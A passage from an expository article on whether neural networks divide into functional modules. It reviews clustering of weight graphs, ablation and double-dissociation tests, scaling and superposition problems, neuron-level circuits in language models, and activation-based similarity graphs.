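To compare a cluster's result x with the random average μ, the researchers computed 2x/(x + μ) and averaged it over all the clusters. A value of 1 means that x equals μ, 1.2 means that x is 1.5 times μ, and 0.67 means that x is half of μ. The table gives the averages for clusters found from the weights of the whole network.

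| Network | Loss of accuracy | Gap between classes | Excitation by one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neurons, digits | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.06 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 | – |

On average, the clusters were more important than random groups in two of the five networks tested and less important in the other three. Hod and colleagues put more weight on a second statistic, the average of −log p, where p is a group's percentile among its random counterparts and the most important groups have the lowest percentiles. This average is sensitive to groups that rank near the top. Chance alone would give 0.98, and the five networks scored between 1.29 and 2.54, so each contained more groups of high importance than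 expected by chance.

These two findings can both hold if clustering picks out a few groups that matter a great deal and many that hardly matter. In the CIFAR-10 network, for example, the second statistic was 1.50, although the average importance was well below that of random groups. Hod and colleagues so recommend using clustering to find parts of a network that deserve closer study. That seems fair, but it means that a typical cluster is not a module with an essential job.

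The gap between classes was below 1 in every network and for both kinds of cluster, meaning that ablating a cluster spread the damage more evenly over the classes than ablating random neurons did. The clusters therefore do not specialize in particular classes. They may do other jobs, since many neurons in an image classifier respond to features like edges and textures that occur in all classes. The visualization results fit this reading. In the ImageNet networks, one image could excite a cluster slightly more than a random group, and the advantage grew to about 20% in VGG-19 when the researchers clustered each layer separately with its neighbouring layers.

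Even this result may partly follow from how the clusters were formed. Two neurons in the same layer end up in one cluster because they have strong connections to the same neighbours, and neurons with shared inputs are easier to excite together. A loss of accuracy after ablating a group shows that the group is necessary for the task as a whole, but not that the network can still do some other job without it, which a double dissociation would require. Hod and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't identify which sub-task a group performs.

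### What happens when researchers build the separation in

Clusters in ordinary networks may be too weak to do separate jobs, so Filan and colleagues tried two ways of strengthening them. In a small network trained on digits, they added a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, since low eigenvalues go with a low n-cut. The other method changes only the starting weights. It gives each hidden neuron one of c random tags, multiplies the weights between neurons with different tags by a number β below 1, and multiplies the weights between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1). With four tags and a β of 0.5, this halves the weights between groups and multiplies the weights inside groups by 2.5, which leaves the average size unchanged. Both methods produced networks that were easier to divide, with little loss of accuracy.

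Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, went further and examined what such groups do. They measure separation by the share of squared weights that lies inside clusters:

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

C is 1 if no connections run between clusters, and about 1/k for a random division into k equal clusters. In an ordinary network for CIFAR-10, spectral clustering into two groups gave a C of only 0.6. Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, also had a C of 0.60 for two clusters, but its C fell to 0.24 for four and 0.12 for eight, slightly below the random values of 0.25 and 0.125. Golechha and colleagues describe the clusters as highly enmeshed, which agrees with the earlier conclusion that trained networks are rather monolithic.

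They then trained networks to minimize

L = L_CE − λC

Here L_CE is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of how badly a network predicts the right answers, and λ sets how strongly training rewards separation. The researchers assigned neurons arbitrarily to clusters of equal size, without first searching for good clusters. After two passes through the fine-tuning data, Pythia-70m had a C of 0.98 with two clusters and 0.95 with eight. Separating the weights is therefore easy, even along boundaries unrelated to what the network had learned.

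The effect on function is harder to establish. In a CIFAR-10 network with four clusters, Golechha and colleagues ablated each cluster in turn, and then all clusters but one. One cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer, and another for trucks. They also pruned the networks to find the circuit for each class. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61.25% more parameters on average than those in the modular one. Part of this difference may follow directly from the loss, which drives most weights between clusters towards zero. A network with fewer substantial weights is likely to have smaller circuits even if its jobs overlap as much as before.

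Earlier versions of the paper also claimed that clusters in a language model specialize. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small with four clusters and counted how many clusters failed on their own for each text sample that the intact model predicted correctly. All four failed on about 30% of samples in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the modular model. But for many samples in the modular model, three of the four clusters succeeded on their own, which makes them more redundant than specialized. In the third version, the researchers report smaller circuits but no increase in task specialization.

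Their experiment on modular addition also shows that weights may become fully modular without any apparent change in the computation. A one-layer transformer solved the task perfectly even when training had cut all connections between clusters in every component. Its internal representation of numbers looked very similar to that of an ordinary network, which suggests that both used the same algorithm.

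Béna and Goodman also relate specialization to the modularity score in their 2021 experiment with two sub-networks that each saw one digit. There are 10,000 possible connections in each direction between the sub-networks. If a share p of them exists, the modularity score is

Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p)

which runs from 0 for full connection to ½ for complete separation. They measured specialization as (own − other)/(own + other), where "own" is how strongly a sub-network is involved with its own digit and "other" is the same for the other digit. Besides the bottleneck measure described earlier, they used two others. One finds the 5% of weights most useful for recognizing a digit and counts how many lie in each sub-network. The other checks how similar a sub-network's activations remain when one digit stays the same and the other changes.

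The measure based on weights did not rise substantially until Q reached about 0.4, with 11% of the connections left. For the other two measures, the earlier threshold of about 1% of connections corresponds to a Q of 0.49. At a Q of 0.35, the sub-networks showed little or no specialization on any of the three measures. Yet 0.35 is above the rule-of-thumb threshold of 0.3 for real modules, and reaching it requires removing more than four fifths of the connections between the sub-networks.

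A likely reason is that Q counts connections but doesn't measure the information they carry, which specialization depends on. Each connection can pass on a continuous number at each of several time steps, so even a hundred connections can carry far more than the single bit the task requires. The experiment covers only one simple task and two sub-networks, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers knew where the boundary lay, each side had its own input, and the two sides needed to exchange almost no information.

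### Starting from the jobs instead

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, started from known jobs and looked for the parts of a network that serve them, without first clustering its graph. Their main network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and took two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, as input. It learned five rules at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each rule had its own output neurons, but all five shared the hidden layers.

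To find the subnetwork for a rule, Shi and colleagues followed these steps:

1. Set a single weight to zero and measure the average squared change in the rule's outputs. Restore the weight and repeat this for all the others.
2. In each layer's weight matrix, keep the weights in the top quarter for that rule, except any with practically no effect.
3. Set all other weights to zero at the same time and leave the biases alone.
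4. Measure the accuracy of what remains on all five rules, as a fraction of the full network's accuracy on each.

The last step could have failed, because weights that matter individually may not work together once the others are removed. Across 30 training runs with an L1 penalty, the subnetworks kept much of the full network's accuracy on their own rule and did worse on the omitted rules. Subnetworks for several rules also did better on those rules than on the rest. The pattern held for logical rules such as AND and XOR, for arithmetic on pictures of digits, and for a small transformer.

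The separation was far from complete. In further experiments, Shi and colleagues gave one rule five times its normal weight during training. When the favoured rule was ab or a(a + b), accuracy on a subnetwork's own rule exceeded the average on the other four by about 0.16 to 0.19, but the margin was much smaller when the favoured rule was a² or b². Margins are small partly because accuracy is the share of binary digits that are correct, so a subnetwork that has lost a rule entirely may still get many digits right by guessing. The rules also overlap. For example, a(a + b) contains both an addition and a multiplication.

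The L1 penalty strongly affected the subnetworks' size and accuracy. Without it, they contained almost a quarter of all weights and still lost some accuracy on their own rule. A weak penalty improved their accuracy without shrinking them much, and a stronger one made them far smaller while keeping their accuracy close to the full network's. An L2 penalty of the same strength gave larger and less accurate subnetworks. This makes sense because an L1 penalty can drive a weight to zero, while an L2 penalty mainly shrinks large weights.

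Specialization also depended on depth. Shi and colleagues scored how concentrated the influence of the selected weights was on single rules. In the third layer of weights, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. The first layer remained much less specialized. This suggests that the early weights compute things that several rules use, and the later ones turn them into separate answers.

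The best evidence that the subnetworks perform identifiable operations comes from recombining them. Shi and colleagues took the subnetwork for addition, rounded its output to binary digits, and passed the result and *a* to the subnetwork for multiplication. The pair computed *a*(*a* + *b*) without retraining. The researchers also computed *a*² and *ab* in parallel and added the results. With the stronger penalties, both arrangements were at least as accurate on this rule as the full network. Without a penalty, the subnetworks could also be recombined, but they were much larger.

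The graph of such a network would not necessarily fall into five clusters, because community detection normally puts each neuron into one group, while these subnetworks can share neurons and weights, especially near the input. The L1 penalty sharpened the division of jobs in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, but in those by Filan and colleagues it made networks less structurally modular relative to their own shuffled copies. The two studies used different tasks and penalty strengths, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a training method can improve functional modularity without improving structural modularity.

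In some networks, no grouping of neurons would separate the tasks well. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks with two different activation functions on the same cognitive tasks. With softplus, a smooth function whose output is always positive, 74% of the units served mainly one of two unrelated tasks, and ablating the two sets of units gave a double-dissociation score of 0.59. With tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, the best assignment of units to tasks found by a search scored only 0.08. As described earlier, the tasks in the tanh networks could still be separated along combinations of units, but a method that sorts whole units into groups could not have isolated them, no matter how the edges of its graph were chosen.

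Different groups of neurons in a trained network can share a job, and one group can do several. Clustering by weights is still a useful way to choose which groups to ablate first, because it takes little compute and the results of Hod and colleagues suggest that it finds some important groups. Calling a cluster a functional module still requires evidence of a double dissociation.

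## When does a graph built from weights mislead?

Part of the mismatch between clusters and jobs may come from the graph. Two networks that compute the same function can have very different weight graphs, and a strong edge can lie on a path that doesn't affect any output. Even a graph without these faults is of little use if single neurons are the wrong units to use as nodes.

### Rescaling a unit changes its edges

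Many networks use ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the sum therefore doubles the output. If you multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, the network's output stays the same, but the graph's edges become stronger on one side of the unit and weaker on the other.

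A small network shows how much this can matter. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden ReLU units, h₁ and h₂, two outputs, y₁ and y₂, and no biases. The weights along the straight paths x₁–h₁–y₁ and x₂–h₂–y₂ are each 1, and the four weights between the paths are each 0.2. The natural division makes each path a group. The edges between the groups have a total weight of 0.8 and each group has a total degree of 4.8, so the n-cut is 2 × 0.8/4.8, or 0.333. Putting x₁, x₂ and h₁ in one group and the rest in the other gives an n-cut of 1.

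Now multiply the weights into h₁ by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10. With inputs of 3 and 5, h₁ outputs 40 instead of 4, but it still adds 4 to y₁ and 0.8 to y₂. The answers remain 5.12 and 6.4. The n-cuts do not stay the same:

| Division | Original | h₁ rescaled by 10 | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁h₁y₁ and x₂h₂y₂ | 0.333 | 0.484 | 0.333 |
| x₁x₂h₁ and h₂y₁y₂ | 1.000 | 0.407 | 1.026 |

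After rescaling, the second division has the lowest n-cut of all 31 ways to split the six nodes in two. The cross edge from x₂ to h₁ now has a weight of 2, twice that of the straight edge from x₂ to h₂. Rescaling by a factor of a little over 7 is enough to reverse the order of the two divisions. Q is less sensitive here, but its best division into two groups wrongly moves y₁ to the other path, because y₁ now has an edge of weight 0.2 to h₂ and only 0.1 to h₁.

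The last column shows a remedy from Filan and colleagues. They rescale every hidden neuron so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias add up to 2, and adjust its outgoing weights to compensate. This cancels any earlier rescaling, so the straight paths again score higher.

Training with a penalty on the eigenvalues of the graph can reduce the penalty just by rescaling neurons, which does not make the network more modular "in any real sense". Normalizing the weights after every training step prevents this. With normalization, the penalty still brought the average n-cut of the pruned networks down from 7.11 to 5.51, so rescaling can't explain the improvement, although test accuracy also fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. The result was less convincing before pruning, when the average n-cut with the penalty was 8.93, higher than the 8.14 average for shuffled copies of the same networks.

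The basic method for turning a trained network into a graph does not correct for the scale of ordinary neurons' weights, so the network's n-cut depends partly on the scales that training produced. The size of this effect is hard to know. These scales are not random, and an L2 penalty favours neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are equally large, which minimizes the sum of squares. For convolutional networks with *batch normalization*, which divides each channel's signal by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned factor, Filan and colleagues apply the same two operations to the weights before building the graph.

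Normalization removes the ambiguity by convention, giving every hidden neuron the same sum of squared incoming weights, even if the neuron is rarely active. With data, one can make a better-motivated choice by multiplying each weight by the typical size of the sending neuron's activation and dividing it by that of the receiving neuron. Rescaling a neuron changes its weights and activations together, so the resulting edge weight stays the same.

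### Silent units and paths that cancel

Activations also show which connections a network uses. In pictures of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are nearly always black. If black is encoded as zero, the weights from a pixel that is black in every training picture never affect the output. Gradient descent never changes them either, because a weight's gradient is proportional to its input. Unless pruning or a penalty on large weights removes them, they keep their random starting values and count in full in the graph.

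Taking absolute values of the weights causes a different problem, because it hides cancellation between paths with opposite signs. The rebuilt toy network from the first section has four hidden units that compute a + c, a − c, b + d and b − d, and its first answer is half their sum. The input c contributes to that answer with a strength of ½ through the first unit and −½ through the second, so it has no net effect. In a graph of absolute weights, however, these two paths add up to 1, the same as the paths from a. Every input appears to matter equally to both answers, although each answer depends on only two inputs.

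Keeping the signs and adding up the paths gives the right result in this network, whose units are linear, but ReLU units make it harder. Suppose one unit outputs x when x is positive, a second outputs x − 1 when that is positive, and both output 0 otherwise. The network subtracts the second output from the first. When x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0, so the network's output rises with x. When x is above 1, both units' outputs rise at the same rate, so the network's output stays at 1. The weights are the same in both cases, so no fixed rule for turning them into edges can describe both.

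Measuring edges on real inputs avoids this problem. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a neuron's activation by an estimate of how strongly a later neuron responds to it, then scales the result by the later neuron's effect on the output. A path from an inactive neuron gets no weight, and contributions with opposite signs can cancel. However, the graph then describes the network's behaviour on the chosen inputs, and different inputs may give different groups.

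### Edges that a layered network cannot have

In a layered network, the chance term in Q assigns expected weight to pairs of nodes that can't be connected. In the original six-node network, x₁ has a total weight of 1.2 and can connect only to two equally well-connected hidden units, so one would expect 0.6 for each, but the formula gives 0.3. It assigns the other 0.6 to edges that can't exist, with 0.15 each for x₁'s edges to x₂, y₁, y₂ and itself.

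If a network's edges run only between adjacent layers, random rejoining places at least half of the expected weight where the network can't have edges. Every real edge joins an odd-numbered layer to an even-numbered one, but random rejoining would put half of the weight among the odd-numbered layers or among the even-numbered ones. The misplaced share grows with depth, and is 68% for a network with four hidden layers and the same total weight between each pair of adjacent layers.

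Graphs with two sides, such as customers and the products they buy, have the same problem. For these, the physicist Michael Barber proposed a *bipartite modularity* in 2007:

Q_B = Σₛ [ lₛ/L − kₛmₛ/L² ]

As before, lₛ is the weight inside group s and L is the total weight. The group's nodes on one side have a total degree of kₛ and those on the other side have a total degree of mₛ. A little algebra gives the difference from the usual score:

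Q_B − Q = Σₛ [ (kₛ − mₛ)/2L ]²

The two scores are equal if every group has the same total degree on both sides, as in both divisions of the original six-node network. They differ most for lopsided groups, such as those entirely within one layer. Q penalizes such groups for lacking edges that could never exist, while Q_B does not.

The mistake also affects the search. For two single units in adjacent layers of a three-layer network, the expected weight in Q is half what it should be, so merging them raises Q too easily. This especially distorts the first merges of the Louvain algorithm. In deeper networks, even Q_B assigns expected weight to some impossible edges, such as those between the input and the third hidden layer. Calculating the expected weight separately for each pair of adjacent layers avoids this. The expected weight between two units is then the total weight leaving the first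 times the total weight entering the second, divided by the total weight between the two layers.

The n-cut has no chance term, so it escapes this problem. But the within-layer shuffles that serve as its null model don't preserve the total weight attached to each neuron, which can make the comparison misleading. For handwritten digits, the networks that Filan and colleagues trained with an L1 penalty and then pruned had an average n-cut of 10.06, while their shuffled copies averaged 2.72. Shuffling may have scattered a few large weights over the layer and left small groups of neurons nearly detached, which pulls the n-cut towards zero. This seems a more likely explanation for the gap than training having made the networks far less modular than chance. A stricter shuffle would also preserve every neuron's total incoming and outgoing weight.

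The test's outcome also depends on the number of groups, which the researcher chooses. When Filan and colleagues divided 40 pruned networks into seven groups, all 40 had a lower n-cut than every one of their 320 shuffled copies, but none did with two groups.

### When the neuron is the wrong node

None of these repairs changes the nodes, so they can't help when one neuron takes part in several unrelated tasks. Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things, such as poetry and dice.

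The best-known explanation is superposition. A layer with two units can store three features by giving them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later unit multiplies the two activations by that feature's pair of numbers, adds the products and sets a negative result to zero. If one feature is present, the unit that reads it outputs 1 and the other two output 0. If two are present, the units that read them each output only 0.5. If all three are present, they cancel and every unit outputs 0. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. Experiments on small networks in 2022 made the idea influential by showing that training can produce such arrangements when features are rare.

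Superposition would be a serious problem for a graph of neurons. Here, three jobs would need three groups, but two units can't be split into three groups. In larger networks, the edges that serve one feature would run through neurons that also serve many others, so the graph would look much more tangled than the computation is.

But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes. For example, a network may have enough units for all its features but store them along directions that don't line up with the units, as the rebuilt toy network does. *Incidental polysemanticity* adds that random starting weights can link several features to the same neuron, and that training can strengthen this overlap even when there are plenty of neurons for all the features. The remedy depends on the cause. A change of coordinates can separate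 the features in the toy network, but it can't give three features independent axes in a two-unit layer.

In a transformer, the choice of coordinates is most arbitrary in the residual stream. Suppose this running total consists of two numbers. One head writes to the first number and one neuron reads it, while another head and neuron use the second, all with weights of 1. If the two numbers are nodes in the graph, it has two separate pieces. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees and rotate all the weights to match, both neurons still receive the same signals, but every head and neuron now has a weight of magnitude 0.71 on both numbers. The graph has become a single piece with equally strong edges. A rotation can therefore create and remove edges, whereas rescaling a unit can only change their strength.

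One can avoid this by leaving the coordinates out of the graph and connecting each writer directly to each reader. The strength of each edge is the sum, over coordinates, of the writer's weight times the reader's weight. This strength is 1 for the two pairs that communicate and 0 for the other two, before and after the rotation.

Rotating the activations of ordinary neurons would generally change what the network computes, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The neurons therefore form a *privileged basis*, and there is some reason to expect training to align features with it. This makes neurons better candidates for nodes than the coordinates of the residual stream, although it doesn't guarantee that each neuron has only one function.

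### Evidence that language models use small sets of neurons

Arora and colleagues measured how much the choice of coordinates matters in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with more than 450,000 MLP neurons. They gave the model the start of a sentence and looked for the units that make it produce a plural verb after "the parents" and a singular one after "the parent". They ranked units by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences and kept the top ones as the circuit. On 40 new pairs, they replaced all the other units' activations with averages. Besides faithfulness, they measured *completeness*, the share of the behaviour that remains after the circuit is removed. The ideal values are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

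An MLP block computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them into an output for the residual stream. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the output's coordinates. Both come from the same block, which suggests that earlier studies found neurons unpromising partly because they examined the output rather than the activations.

The attribution method also affected the results. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, averages gradients over a series of steps between two inputs. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which treats each nonlinear operation as a fixed multiplication when computing the gradient. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

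These circuits were as small as circuits made of features from *sparse autoencoders*. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that re-express activations as combinations of features from a much larger set, with only a few active at once. Researchers developed them largely to undo superposition. The autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly and can split one feature into several, so using the model's own neurons removes a source of error when they perform as well.

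Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with high attribution on this example, picked 23 with informative descriptions, and sorted those by hand into six groups, with roles such as representing Texas or preparing to name a capital. Changing the activations of any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group changed the answer to the capital of another state. For most of the dataset's 50 questions, adjusting a single neuron was enough to change the answer from the capital to the state.

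Here the neurons behave like functional modules, but the researchers chose the groups with the answer in mind, after excluding 12 neurons by hand. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons, so they omit any contribution from the attention heads. The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%, so the graph is still tangled.

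Other work also finds computations that rely on few neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Feucht and colleagues that identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that perform base-10 addition. The model uses them for both plain sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours. Shilov and colleagues also report that Tigges and colleagues could use short descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model to predict when those neurons would respond strongly. Shilov and colleagues' own search for groups of neurons in Llama could explain part of the computation on only 10.3% of prompts, so computations that rely on small sets of neurons may well be the exception.

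Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that the field misread the evidence for superposition. A well-known neuron in an image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed to show that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata thinks the neuron detects pointed, V-shaped contours. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. He calls the general pattern, in which a neuron starts with one concept and adds related ones, *recursive generalization*. One language neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

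thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes the essay's figures at length. They come from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. The audit counts "poles", apparently the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. About 90% of the poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. For the older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. In 2023, he had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

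This jump comes partly from a change of standard. The 2023 project counted a neuron only if a short description written by GPT-4 accounted for more than half of the variation in its activation, as the post on superposition and polysemanticity explains. Having "one main meaning" is a weaker requirement, because a neuron can meet it and still respond to other things much of the time. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

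The dispute matters less for graphs than it might seem. If Cammarata is right, a neuron is a sensible node, but a readable neuron can still take part in many computations. A detector of V shapes is useful for recognizing cats, cars and flames, so an algorithm that puts it in a single group will misplace it for at least two of those uses. Arora and colleagues studied narrow tasks chosen in advance, where a small set of neurons can suffice even if those neurons also serve other tasks. Li and Subramani found that the highest-ranked neurons varied a great deal between examples of the same task, which is another reason for caution.

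### Looking for better parts

If neurons are too coarse, one can split them. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) try to split a polysemantic neuron into purer features by identifying the circuits relevant to each. A V-shape detector could then appear in the graph once for each use, and each copy could belong to a different group.

Another option is to train a network whose neurons are easier to read. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does this with a small language model for children's stories. Given a sentence about a hungry character looking for something, the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98, and its circuit contains a neuron for hunger. Forcing that neuron strongly negative made "eat" and "ate" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. This is one example in a small model, and it doesn't show whether neurons are good nodes in networks not designed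 to be readable.

The *Local Interaction Basis*, a method from 2024, changes the coordinates of an existing network. For each layer, it discards directions that later layers do not use. It then rotates the rest to line up with the strongest effects on the next layer, and scales each direction by its importance for the output. The directions become the nodes of a graph, and their effects on each other become the edges. In small networks for modular addition and image classification, this gave sparser connections than principal component analysis, the standard method of picking the directions in which activations vary most. In language models it brought no substantial improvement. The new basis has no more directions than the layer has units, so if a layer stores more features than units, they cannot each have their own node.

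Parameter decomposition splits up the weights instead. *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, introduced in 2025, optimises a set of components to add up to the network's original weights. It also optimises for simple components and for using as few of them as possible on any one input. A component can span many neurons and several layers, and two components can share neurons.

The rebuilt toy network shows why splitting the weights might work where grouping neurons fails. The weights to the hidden units can be split into two components, one with only the weights from a and b and the other with only those from c and d. The inputs are again a = 2, b = 3, c = 4 and d = 3.

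| Components kept | Hidden units | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 6, −2, 6, 0 | 5 | 7 |
| weights from a and b | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 5 | 0 |
| weights from c and d | 4, −4, 3, −3 | 0 | 7 |

Both components use all four neurons, but removing either one takes away its own answer and leaves the other intact, which is a double dissociation.

A search might not find this split. If every training example needs both sums, using the weights as a single block does at least as well as using two components each time. Separating the components helps only if some inputs need just one sum, for example because c and d are zero. The method therefore depends on the data, as edges based on attribution do.

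Attribution-based parameter decomposition recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including one that stored features in superposition, but it took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. A successor from later in 2025, *stochastic parameter decomposition*, learns how much of each component can be removed on a given input without changing the output, and tests this with random partial ablations. It was less sensitive to its settings and handled slightly larger networks, but these were still far smaller than the language models in which Arora and colleagues traced circuits of neurons.

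## What do graphs built from activations and attributions find?

Running a network on data lets us link its units by how they behave instead of by their weights. An edge can join two units that are active on the same inputs, react to the same changes in an input, or affect the same outputs. These edges can be strong even between units in the same layer, which have no weights between them. In small image classifiers, the kind of edge largely determines which units are grouped together. In a language model, edges based on attribution have produced thousands of small groups of neurons that pass ablation tests, but the groups explain only part of the computation, and only on about a tenth of prompts.

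### Similar inputs or similar effects

Lange and colleagues run a network on K inputs and compute four measures of similarity for every pair of hidden units i and j in a layer. In the formulas, hᵢ is the activation of unit i, h̄ᵢ is its average, xₚ is one number in the input, y_q is one output, and k indexes the K inputs.

- *Covariance* is high if the units are active together: (1/(K − 1)) |Σₖ (hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ)|
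- *Input sensitivity* is high if the same small changes in the input affect both units: (1/K) |Σₖ Σₚ (∂hᵢ/∂xₚ)(∂hⱼ/∂xₚ)|
- *Output sensitivity* is high if both units affect the same outputs: (1/K) |Σₖ Σ_q (∂y_q/∂hᵢ)(∂y_q/∂hⱼ)|
- The *loss Hessian* is high if the effect of one unit on the network's error depends on the other unit: (1/K) |Σₖ ∂²loss/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ|

The first two are *upstream* measures of what drives the units, and the last two are *downstream* measures of how the units affect the output. The loss Hessian is the second-derivative test that Lipson suggested. Each measure also has a normalized version, which divides the similarity of units i and j by √(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ), where Sᵢᵢ is the similarity of unit i to itself. This keeps a few highly variable units from dominating the graph. Normalized covariance is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation.

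A small network shows how the two families can conflict. It takes two unrelated numbers, u and v, and returns their sum and their difference. Hidden units 1 and 2 both copy u, while units 3 and 4 both copy v. The first output adds units 1 and 3, and the second subtracts unit 4 from unit 2. If u and v each have a variance of 1 and the loss is the sum of squared errors, the measures are:

| Measure | Units 1 and 2 | Units 3 and 4 | Units 1 and 3 | Units 2 and 4 |
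|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output sensitivity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss Hessian | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The two remaining pairs score 0 on every measure. The upstream graphs therefore group unit 1 with unit 2, and the downstream graphs group it with unit 3. Each division has a Q of 0.5 on its own graph and −0.5 on the other. Ablating units 1 and 3 removes the sum and leaves the difference intact, while ablating units 1 and 2 removes u from both answers. If the jobs are computing the two outputs, only the downstream groups are functional modules.

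Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, on handwritten digits. They varied the strength of dropout and of the L1 and L2 penalties, and discarded 21 networks with accuracy below 80%. For each layer and measure, they then searched for the division with the highest Q.

Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did, especially for the upstream measures, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many units. The number of groups hardly changed, but the units within a group became more alike. Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout makes units behave like near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one can stand in when another drops out. This may also explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' weight graphs easier to divide. A high Q can therefore indicate redundancy instead of a division of labour,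 since ten near-copies may do no more than one unit could.

The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other about which units belong together, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Training did not create this split, which was slightly sharper in 500 untrained networks. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was also present in the untrained networks. Strong L1 penalties brought moderate agreement between the families, but only for the downstream measures without normalization.

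Recognizing handwritten digits may not divide naturally into subtasks, so the families might agree better on other tasks. Lange and colleagues also question whether the null model in Q, which comes from random graphs, suits units that merely behave alike. All four measures compare only two units at a time, so they can miss dependencies among three or more.

### Neurons that matter on the same prompts

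Shilov and colleagues applied community detection to Llama 3.1 8B, using edges that depend on both activity and effect. They gave the model ten million prompts, half of them from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical texts. They added about half a million prompts chosen for particular behaviours, such as writing code or answering quiz questions. For each prompt x, they computed the attribution of every MLP neuron j in layer ℓ:

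a(x) = | h(x) × ∂ log p(ŷ | x)/∂h(x) |

Here h is the neuron's activation and p(ŷ | x) is the probability the model assigns to ŷ, its top prediction for the next token (a word or part of a word). If a neuron has an activation of 2 and the derivative is 0.3, its attribution is 0.6. Setting the neuron to zero would lower the log probability of ŷ by about 0.6 if the effect is linear. Because of the absolute value, neurons that make ŷ less likely can also have large attributions.

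The researchers computed attributions only at the last position in the prompt and kept the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 neurons per prompt. They left out the last two layers because attributions there seemed less concentrated on a few neurons. As a check, they compared their attributions with the arithmetic neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found in layer 18 by another method. The 40 neurons with the highest average attribution included 17 of the 28 for addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

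An edge between two neurons depends on how often both are in the top five on the same prompt. The raw count would be misleading, because neurons that are often in the top five will often appear together by chance. Suppose two unrelated neurons each appear on 1% of ten million prompts. The first appears on 100,000 prompts, and the second appears on about 1% of those, so both appear on about 1,000 prompts.

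Shilov and colleagues therefore use a *z-score*, which measures how unusual the count is given how often each neuron appears. The usual formula subtracts the expected count from the actual one and divides by the standard deviation, which is roughly the square root of the expected count when meetings are rare. For the two neurons above, the standard deviation is about 32, so 1,100 meetings would give a z-score of only about 3. The researchers kept edges with a z-score of at least 8 and at least five meetings. The table shows what these limits imply for pairs of equally frequent neurons:

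| Prompts on which each neuron appears | Meetings expected by chance | Meetings needed for a z-score of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,253 |
| 3,500 (about average) | 1.2 | 11 |
| 300 | 0.009 | 1 |

For very rare neurons, a single coincidence would pass the limit on z-scores, which is why the minimum of five meetings is useful.

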